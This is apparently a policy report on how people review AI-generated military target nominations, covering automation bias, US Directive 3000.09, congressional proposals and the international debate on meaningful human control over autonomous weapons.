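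Approvals need checking as well as rejections. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements. If an auditor re-examined 200 approvals from each reviewer and found every error, there would be about three in the careful reviewer's sample and about nine in the passive reviewer's. The auditor would need fresh evidence to find them. Requiring a one-minute reason for each approval would add about 15 hours per thousand nominations, but it would make refusing less burdensome relative to approving.

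*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person already agreed with the AI, we can't tell whether they relied on it. Recording the reviewer's judgment before the AI's advice appears solves part of this problem, since an auditor can see how often the reviewer disagreed at first and then gave way.

Another warning sign to watch for, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, is reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Reviewers may be checking less carefully, or they may have become more skilled. Planted errors could show which explanation is right.

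### What armed forces have proposed

The changes to Maven after the Minab strike mainly concern the intelligence that reviewers receive. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, focuses on what people do during the review. In its hypothetical scenario, a commander receives an AI recommendation at 2:47 a.m., with a confidence score of 0.94 and 90 seconds to decide. The legal officer has 30 seconds to advise, and the commander has no standard procedure to follow.

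The article argues that Australia's March 2026 military AI policy sets out principles but no operational standard. The article offers five draft procedures for units to adapt and try out, as examples rather than official doctrine.

| Draft procedure | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Confidence call-and-response | The operator reads out the recommendation, confidence score, model and source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each one |
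| Bias flag | Staff mark targets when the data come from a partner or an unknown source, or when the model has recently changed |
| Second pair of eyes | Another authority must agree to strikes above a set level of risk, or to those a partner recommends |
| Legal script | The legal officer asks five set questions before the commander authorizes the strike |
| After-action review | The unit records the model, its confidence, any data flags and the evidence that people used to verify the target |

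The legal script is the most promising because the officer must first answer whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". The last question, what the officer would want to know with ten more seconds, works like a cognitive forcing function. But five questions in 30 seconds leave six seconds each, so the officer has time to recite an answer but not to open another file.

The civilian evidence helps identify gaps in the other drafts. Reading a confidence score aloud ensures that the commander hears it but doesn't make it accurate. The second authority would have a specified rank and role but would not need a separate source of information. The bias flag triggers more documentation and can lead to a later review, but it does not stop a strike. The after-action records would cover strikes and not refusals, so they couldn't show whether reviewers were rejecting too much or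 too little. None of the five drafts calls for planting known errors.

The article gives no trial results for these procedures. Shereshevsky reported that researchers have tested explanations on Israeli military personnel, but only in an experiment. The West Point cadets all judged before they saw advice, so their results can't show whether judging first helped. The evidence for planted errors, workload limits and audits of approvals comes from laboratories, hospitals and airports. No published trial seems to have tested any of these measures on people reviewing real strike nominations, though militaries may have run trials in secret.

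An exercise without live weapons would be a reasonable place to start. A unit could plant outdated records among sound target nominations, have half of its reviewers make their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation, and count the errors caught, the sound targets rejected and the minutes spent.

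## What US policy requires: appropriate levels of human judgment

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not require any of these measures. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, and the Pentagon last updated it in January 2023. It is internal policy, not law, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

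The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions about force. Its replacement, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), keeps this central requirement in almost identical wording.

This rule covers how weapons are designed, so a weapon can comply by giving the operator a chance to use judgment, even if the operator then approves every target at a glance. A separate paragraph requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates these weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, but the directive does not specify what a careful approval involves.

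Judgment over the use of force also doesn't require a person to approve each target. A commander who sends a weapon to search an area for enemy radars for two hours has already judged where, when and against what to use force. The weapon may then strike a radar that no person has looked at. The directive allows for this, since many of its rules cover weapons that choose their own targets.

### Who selects the target

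Some weapons need a senior review, depending mostly on who selects their targets. Three top officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

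| Type of weapon | What it does once activated | Senior review in the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected | Not needed |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets itself, while an operator can step in and stop it | Needed, except for certain defensive uses against equipment |
| Other autonomous | Selects and engages targets itself | Needed, except for non-lethal, non-physical attacks on equipment, such as jamming |

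The defensive exemption covers weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks. In 2023 the Pentagon extended it to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. A new system that worked like Patriot in automatic mode would probably qualify, since Patriot defends bases and fires at missiles and aircraft. The kind of weapon that killed Lieutenant White could therefore skip the senior review, but would still have to meet the directive's rules on design, testing and training.

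Neither version bans weapons that select people as targets. The 2012 text explicitly excluded them from the defensive exemption, and the 2023 text also excludes them by limiting the exemption to weapons that target equipment. Such weapons would need the senior review. Michael Horowitz directed the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 update and co-wrote the paper on the nine-country aircraft experiment. He told reporters at the time of the update that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

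The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. The 2012 text did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 waiver paragraph omits that restriction, though another paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* covers notification of these waivers.

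The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is the rule closest to an approval step. It requires an operator to select each target or "specific target group", a term the 2023 text defines for the first time. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group. A weapon told to destroy any tank of a certain model counts as autonomous, because a model is not a specific target group and the weapon itself selects the targets.

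However, the definition does not specify how carefully the operator must select. It allows software to point out possible targets and rank selected ones, provided the operator keeps control over the decision to select. An operator who clicks "approve" on a nomination after 20 seconds apparently meets that condition.

The Pentagon also changed its definition of target selection. The 2012 definition was "the determination" that a target is to be engaged, which sounds like a decision. In 2023 this became "the identification" of a target for engagement, which could also describe software nominating a building. The drafters may have intended no difference, but the new wording makes it harder to tell who selected a target that software found and a person accepted.

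### Defaults when nobody answers

The 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that they would not start selecting their own targets if they lost contact with their operators. This was a consent design, because the weapon could not add targets without the operator. The 2023 text omits this rule. A weapon intended to choose targets after losing contact would still usually need the senior review, because it would have an autonomous mode. But the officials could approve it, whereas the 2012 rule prohibited the design for semi-autonomous weapons.

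The 2023 text also tightened the default for a weapon that cannot finish an engagement in the time its commander intended. The 2012 text required the weapon to stop or "seek" more input from the operator before continuing. Read literally, this could have allowed it to request input, receive none, and continue anyway. The 2023 text replaced "seek" with "obtain" and added limits on the area in which the weapon may act.

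### Tests for weapons and for people

Both versions require realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. The 2012 version required tests, training and procedures to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected. The 2023 version requires them to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will do so, which is a weaker but more realistic standard, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in war. The 2023 version also added rules for weapons that contain AI. For example, testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data.

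Operators must be able to readily understand the interface, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. The armed services must teach operators the system's limitations and certify that they have the training to exercise appropriate judgment. The Department of Defense also requires "data sources that are transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel".

These rules would help a reviewer, but the directive doesn't set a number for how well the reviewer must perform. Its definition of failure includes human error and poor interaction between people and machines. It requires designers to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" but doesn't specify what level is acceptable. One under secretary oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the weapon's autonomous functions, but these would not necessarily include a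 catch rate for the operator.

US policy defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, and this definition creates another gap. It clearly covers a missile that veers into a market. It less clearly covers the strike on the school in Minab, if the UN mission is right that US forces aimed at that building. Nobody has shown that commanders meant to kill schoolchildren, so one could call the result unintended. But if they meant to hit the building because a database listed it as a military facility, the weapon did what its operators intended. Tests for unintended engagements might never examine that kind of mistake.

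### Software that only recommends

The directive applies to weapon systems. In 2023, the Pentagon explicitly excluded autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". This exclusion probably covers most uses of Maven.

Whether the directive covers a piece of software depends on how closely the software is tied to a weapon. Patriot's software for classifying aircraft is part of a weapon system, so the directive's rules on testing and interfaces apply to it. If software at a headquarters made the same kind of classification mistake and sent the target to a separate unit with its own missiles, the directive would govern the missile and its controls, but probably not the headquarters software.

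The directive's 2023 text has rules for AI inside weapons, so NOTUS goes too far when it reports that the directive does not cover the use and testing of AI. The claim is fair for a language model that helps staff draw up a list of targets.

Other rules still apply to such software. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI cover its AI in general and call for personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care." Targeting doctrine and the law of war also govern any strike that follows. But the directive's duties, such as certifying operators and demonstrating before fielding that people can exercise judgment, do not clearly extend to an analyst using Maven.

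*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues for treating an AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. The software would then face the same kind of scrutiny as the weapon. But developers change software far more often than missiles, so the Pentagon would have to decide which changes were large enough to need another review.

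### "Always in the loop"

Officials describe the policy in stronger terms than the text supports. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". Neither version of the directive uses the phrase "in the loop", and both set out how the Pentagon can approve weapons that choose their own targets.

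The official may have meant that a person always decides to activate the weapon and answers for the result, which would be compatible with the directive. But many people will take "in the loop", as Scharre defines it, to mean that a person approves each target before the weapon fires. Patriot's automatic mode does not work that way, and neither would a weapon that the Pentagon approved to search an area on its own.

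The official's statement is more likely to be literally true for a strike that begins with Maven, but it would also be true of the hurried reviewer from the earlier example. Someone could argue that this reviewer is not taking "appropriate care", but the directive sets no minimum review time or catch rate that would settle the argument.

### Why the drafters chose "appropriate"

The US government called "appropriate" a flexible term in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, explaining that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. A ship under attack from 20 missiles may have a minute or two to respond, while a planned strike on a building can often wait a day. A mandatory ten-minute review would leave the ship defenseless and might still be too short for the building strike. Hawley criticized the strict consent rule that followed the second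 Patriot shootdown on similar grounds.

Horowitz told NOTUS that the drafters had made the 2023 version adaptable to new technologies. He was not very worried about another update, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that innovation could make any AI policy outdated within six months.

Human Rights Watch objects that the directive does not define "appropriate". The directive's glossary defines terms as technical as "state transition matrix" but has no entry for "appropriate" or "human judgment". Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes a critic who says that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems." In the same article, Lushenko, who surveyed officers about their trust in AI, says more mildly that "appropriate levels of human judgment" is open to interpretation, as is its international rival,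 "meaningful human control".

The argument for flexibility is a good reason not to set one numerical standard for every weapon, but a weaker reason to set none. The Pentagon could, for example, require recent imagery and a minimum review time for planned strikes on buildings, and exempt missile defense. Horowitz's confidence that the military prefers reliable weapons also doesn't account for mistakes by the reviewer, because even a perfectly reliable missile will hit the wrong building if someone approves the strike.

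Courts have clarified the vague standard of "reasonable care" through published decisions about particular accidents. The senior reviews could do the same for "appropriate", but the Pentagon keeps them private. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson said the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore can't tell what level of judgment officials have accepted, or whether they have ever rejected a weapon for allowing too little.

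US allies use similarly flexible wording. The Cove lists "appropriate human oversight" in British policy and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO's principles. This similarity does not make the US wording any easier to apply.

### The update that President Trump ordered

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on June 5, requires the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and review it every year. As of early December, there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued the update, so the 2023 text appears to still be in force. The Pentagon could have issued a new version without announcing it, but it published both earlier versions.

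The memorandum says little about what the update would change. The update should ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. AI must also be controllable, which the memorandum defines as people being able to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Both a veto design and a system that people correct only after a bad strike could meet this definition. The memorandum mentions human oversight only to criticize other countries for neglecting it. It doesn't tell the Pentagon whether to keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

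The memorandum's wider purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI, so some members of Congress expect looser rules. In a June letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use judgment. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes the order as a possible sign of major change. Both were reacting to the order, not to a new text.

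A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic earlier in the year added to the concern. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March after it refused to remove contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

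The Pentagon is preparing to use many more of the weapons that the directive governs. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems should begin operating by October 1, 2027. Its mission is to build them quickly and in large numbers. If one operator supervises dozens of them, officials will have to decide whether a few seconds of attention per target allows an appropriate level of human judgment.

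Trump has also endorsed human involvement in general terms. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of an agreement with China's president, Xi Jinping, in November. "Involve" is even looser than "appropriate", because it covers a person who approves a list without reading it.

### What Congress might add

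The Senate's version of the defense bill for fiscal 2027 would write part of the policy into law. According to NOTUS, it would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without the "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also bar AI from deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon, and require the Pentagon to report to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons.

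The clause on planning could matter more than its familiar wording suggests, because the directive applies the phrase to the design of weapons, while the bill would apply it to the planning of attacks, where software such as Maven is mostly used. But the bill does not say what that judgment should consist of either, so a court or inspector would have no definition with which to reject a very quick approval.

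Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision to a defense bill meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). Authority alone would not give them the time or information to catch an error.

The House Armed Services Committee's version would instead direct the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a potential "big change". The revision could extend the directive's testing and training rules to decision-support software, which the Senate's clause would not necessarily do.

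Congress was still working on its annual defense bill in early December and may have changed these clauses since the committees approved them. Horowitz defends flexible policy, but he told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing into law that human decisions are central to the use of force. A law would at least be harder to change than a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite by itself.

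### The directive and the four conditions

The 2023 directive deals only in part with each of the four things an approval step needs.

| Condition | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Trained operators and an interface they can readily understand | How many targets one person may review in a shift |
| Time | Engagements that end within the time and area the commander intended | How long a person has to decide before the weapon fires |
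| Independent information | Data sources that relevant personnel can understand and audit | Whether the reviewer has any source besides the system's own |
| Power to refuse | Clear ways to switch functions off, and an operator's choice of target for semi-autonomous weapons | What a refusal costs the person who makes it |

The directive is strongest on the power to refuse, because it defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. It is weakest on time, since its only time limit is on how long the weapon may act. The rule on data sources could help a reviewer notice that a record is old, but auditing one database doesn't replace checking a recent photograph.

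The Pentagon could fill some of these gaps without rewriting the directive. Before a weapon that needs senior review enters service, the three officials must verify that its interfaces, procedures and training "have been demonstrated to allow" appropriate judgment. They could require the demonstration to include planted errors and a realistic workload, and refuse to field the weapon if operators caught too few of the errors. Nothing in the public record shows whether they have done so.

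Even then, the test would not cover most strikes that start with a recommendation from Maven. The missile in such a strike is usually semi-autonomous at most, so it needs no senior review, and the software that proposed the target is probably not a weapon system.

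## What meaningful human control asks for

In international debate, the main alternative to the Pentagon's wording is "meaningful human control". Article 36, a small British campaign group, introduced the phrase in an April 2013 paper on the UK's policy toward autonomous weapons. The group wanted governments to guarantee meaningful human control over every individual attack.

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Several governments soon started using the phrase "meaningful human control."

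The phrase spread partly because nobody had defined it. Few governments would oppose meaningful control, and each could decide later how much control it had agreed to. A state that wanted a ban could take the phrase to rule out any weapon that picks its own targets, while a state with Patriot batteries could say that its crews already had meaningful control. Article 36 wanted governments to accept the principle first and negotiate its content afterwards. In 2016 it argued that "meaningful" was better than "appropriate" because it expresses a general principle and depends less on context.

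### What the person must know and do

The researcher Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 explained the phrase in more detail in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the 2016 talks. They start from two situations they expect most people to reject. In one, a machine uses force without any human control. In the other, a person presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding what is going on.

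Roff and Moyes require the technology to be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user must have accurate information about the intended result, the technology and the setting in which it will operate. People must exercise judgment in time to affect the outcome and have some ability to intervene, and somebody must be accountable. These conditions apply to each attack, because otherwise a commander could count a month of strikes across a city as one attack and approve it once.

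Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set a somewhat lower standard in their 2015 primer, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 US policy directive, and Horowitz later oversaw its update. In their account, operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Designers must also build and test the weapon for effective control, and the military must train the people who operate it.

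Horowitz and Scharre wanted a standard that ordinary weapons could meet. Soldiers have long fired artillery at places they can't see, and they can't stop a shell once it's fired. Their standard therefore doesn't require the ability to intervene after launch, which Roff and Moyes treat as part of control.

Both accounts require good information, but neither requires it to come from a source independent of the machine. An operator could meet all of Horowitz and Scharre's conditions and still miss most of the software's errors, as many experienced radiologists did when a suggested rating was wrong.

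### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven took a different approach in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They drew on a theory of moral responsibility in which a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and can be considered the person's own. They turned this theory into two conditions, tracking and tracing.

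A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a military wants to strike a barracks, and the building becomes a clinic. The commanders would not want to bomb a clinic, so a system that tracks their reasons must respond to the change. New imagery might correct the record, or an analyst might notice ambulances and withdraw the nomination. If the nomination would go ahead no matter who is in the building, the system fails the condition, even if a person approves it.

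The tracing condition requires that what the system did can be traced to at least one person who understood its capabilities and likely effects, and who understood that others could rightly hold them responsible. If the military struck the clinic, a signature from an officer who believed the software was never wrong would not be enough. A commander who knew that the software's records were often out of date, and chose to rely on them, could meet the condition. Tracing is therefore stricter than naming an approver, who might be the person in Elish's moral crumple zone.

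Neither condition requires a person to act just before the weapon fires. Tracking is hard to verify because it depends on how the system would behave if the facts were different. A military could test part of tracking by planting an outdated record in an exercise and seeing whether anything stopped the strike.

### Control before the last click

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch lawyer who has studied how militaries choose targets, thinks the debate pays too much attention to the operator and the weapon. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she looks at how a conventional air strike works. A pilot might receive the coordinates of a planned target, fly there and release a guided bomb through cloud. The pilot can't see the target and did not establish what it was or estimate the harm to civilians.

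This ordinary strike involved no autonomous weapon, yet it would lack meaningful human control if judged only by what the pilot knew. Ekelhof argues that control is instead spread across the whole targeting process, including the analysts who investigated the building, the planners who chose the bomb, the lawyer and the commander. It therefore cannot be judged from the last click.

This fits the US targeting cycle, in which most checks happen before the final approval. A quick final approval may do little harm if the earlier checks are good, but if they are bad, even a careful officer may not have the information to make up for them.

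But control can look distributed when it isn't, for example if the analyst, the planner and the lawyer all read the same software summary. Early checks also go out of date, and sometimes only the last person can see what has changed. The F-15E officer over Serbia saw an apparent church in the last 12 seconds that the operations center had missed, and steered the weapon away from it.

### The duty to verify a target

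Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, already requires people who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and tactics that minimize harm to civilians, and must not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

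The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but most states regard the basic duty as binding on everyone, and the Pentagon's law-of-war manual requires feasible precautions. Many states take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

Article 57 sets no minimum review time. A Patriot crew facing an incoming missile may be able to check very little, so a 20-second review could be lawful. That would be much harder to defend for a planned strike on a building if a recent photograph was available and the attack could wait a day. Because Article 57 also applies to people who plan an attack, an officer's quick approval may be lawful if others have already verified the target.

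A commander who chose the number of nominations and reviewers has a weaker argument that there were too many nominations for careful checks to be feasible. The protocol also requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a house or school is not in military use. An officer who hardly looks at a file may never feel any doubt, so the presumption protects civilians only if somebody examines the evidence.

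In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. US planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply agency but had its location wrong, and their databases still placed the embassy at its old address. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets. It nevertheless advised against an investigation, because the aircrew had been given the wrong target and senior leaders had received wrong information from another agency. A prosecutor may find nobody to charge for an error in a database, although a state can still be responsible for a strike when no individual is guilty of a crime.

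### Twenty seconds under each account

Suppose a trained officer reads the software's own data for 20 seconds, about as long as the reported reviews in Gaza, and then approves a planned strike on a building. The officer can refuse, and the strike could wait until the next day. In one version, analysts confirmed the building's use from a separate source that morning, but the officer did not open their work. In the other, nobody checked anything except the software's output.

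None of these writers judged this exact case, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from their conditions.

| Standard | Analysts had checked the building | Nobody had checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Probably fails, because the officer barely understands the situation | Fails |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes if the officer knows about the check and has reason to trust it | Probably fails for lack of information |
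| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Probably passes, if the analysts could have stopped the nomination | Fails on tracking, but may pass on tracing |
| Ekelhof | Probably passes, because people exercised control earlier | Fails |
| Article 57 | Probably met | Probably breached, because more checking was feasible |

The strike that nobody checked fails all the standards, though for different reasons. The standards differ more on the building that analysts had checked. Roff and Moyes care whether the person using force understands the attack, while Ekelhof would accept an officer who relies on colleagues, as the pilot does. In her account, the officer's approval could be a rubber stamp while an earlier step still worked as a buffer.

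These accounts also suggest different remedies. Roff and Moyes's conditions suggest giving the officer more time and information. Ekelhof's argument might support hiring analysts, and the tracking condition might support updating the records. For a planned strike on a building, hiring analysts or updating the records would probably prevent more errors than giving the officer another minute with the same screen.

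### What governments want

The United States and Russia both oppose a new treaty on autonomous weapons and argue that the existing law of war is enough. Throughout the talks, the US has preferred the term "human judgment" to "meaningful human control".

China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 working paper, it described unacceptable weapons as ones that are lethal, operate without human control throughout a mission, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and evolve beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five features, the ban would cover almost no weapons that a military would want. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though their statement did not address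 AI that warns or advises those humans.

Many other states want binding rules. At the 2025 talks, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate from the existing draft. A year later, more than 70 supported doing so, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that goes further than the draft. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would also limit other autonomous weapons to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This rule would keep autonomous weapons away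 from many of the targets for which old information is most dangerous, such as a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning but may carry only civilians by the afternoon.

### The draft and what negotiators removed

*Rolling text* (2025) is a draft by a UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). As of December 18, 2025, it called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and didn't use the word "meaningful". To provide this control, states should have a human assess the legal obligations and should limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. They should also ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time, and that it can't significantly change its own mission without human intervention.

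The draft also told states to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The clause addresses the possibility that a person is formally in control but still defers to the machine. In March, the campaign Stop Killer Robots called automation bias a threat to meaningful human control. But the draft doesn't say which measures would work. A state could show its operators a slide about automation bias and claim to have complied, although warnings and training haven't reliably protected people from it in experiments.

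The experts met for the last time from August 31 to September 4, 2026. At the September 3 session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Switzerland called that day's revised text the minimum needed to move forward and warned against further deletions. Austria and Brazil took a similar view.

The United States and Russia forced negotiators to remove several safeguards, including a requirement for humans to review targets that AI had selected, according to a Washington Post report relayed by IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). That requirement was the closest thing in the text to a required approval step. Citing the same report, Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), published by China's state news agency Xinhua, adds that the changes came on the last day, in a closed meeting without cameras or civil society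 observers. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21, compares the adopted report with the June draft. According to the article, the provisions missing from the adopted report include the limit on the number of engagements and the requirement that states be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain what a weapon does. Russia, India and Israel had objected that some of these terms were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham replied that the terms were already used in AI and robotics, and offered definitions suited to autonomous weapons.

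Negotiators also removed a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. Israel argued that attackers must legally make a reasonable assessment from the information they have, but need not foresee a weapon's effects. The United States considered the clause redundant. Austria replied that the clause fully reflected existing law and that no delegation had questioned it before. If Austria was right, the deletion changes nobody's legal duties. Losing the limit on engagements may matter more, because it was one of the few provisions that would have restricted how much a weapon could do between human decisions.

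The clause on automation bias may have survived. Hankyoreh 21 does not list it among the deletions, and Armenia had welcomed safeguards on bias in the September 3 draft.

### Whose control

The experts also argued about word order. The June draft required "human judgement and control", and the final text refers to "control and human judgement". Supporters of the earlier wording, including Pakistan and Portugal, worried that the new order could allow control without a human. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked for the word "human" to apply to both nouns. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

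In 2025, Pakistan defined judgment as deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible steps to reduce it. It defined control as being able to act on those decisions by starting, stopping or changing an attack. An approval step needs both. By these definitions, an officer with 20 seconds and a working "reject" button has control but little opportunity for judgment. Someone who studies the file thoroughly but can't stop the strike is unable to act on their judgment.

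On the last day, before the report was adopted, Türkiye's delegate said that the references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control, according to the United Nations transcript.

The text may not apply to the officer who approves a strike in 20 seconds anyway. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), it describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing death without intervention by a human operator. Targeting software and a missile that can't strike until an officer clicks "approve" would presumably fall outside this description, even if the officer reads almost nothing before clicking.

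The boundary is uncertain, though. EJIL: Talk! points out that the text covers components that merely operate together, so it might include a loose network of sensors and software that feeds a weapon. The chair said on the last day that what matters is what a system can do. On that reading, Patriot might count as autonomous even when its crew approves every shot, because it also has an automatic mode.

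The chair also made almost the same distinction as the Pentagon between people picking out a particular enemy formation and a weapon choosing its own targets within a category.

### The review conference

Human Rights Watch said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the adopted report did not reflect all the progress states had made but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The decision on whether to negotiate one fell to the CCW's review conference in November.

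The conference did not open negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. But the convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the proposal had shrunk to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 both phrases had been removed.

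States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be legally binding. Løvold, who plainly favours a treaty, concludes that states serious about one will have to pursue it elsewhere. Governments did this for antipersonnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after disappointing talks under the same convention. Both treaties have more than 100 parties, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could define meaningful human control in detail and still not bind the militaries with the most advanced targeting software.
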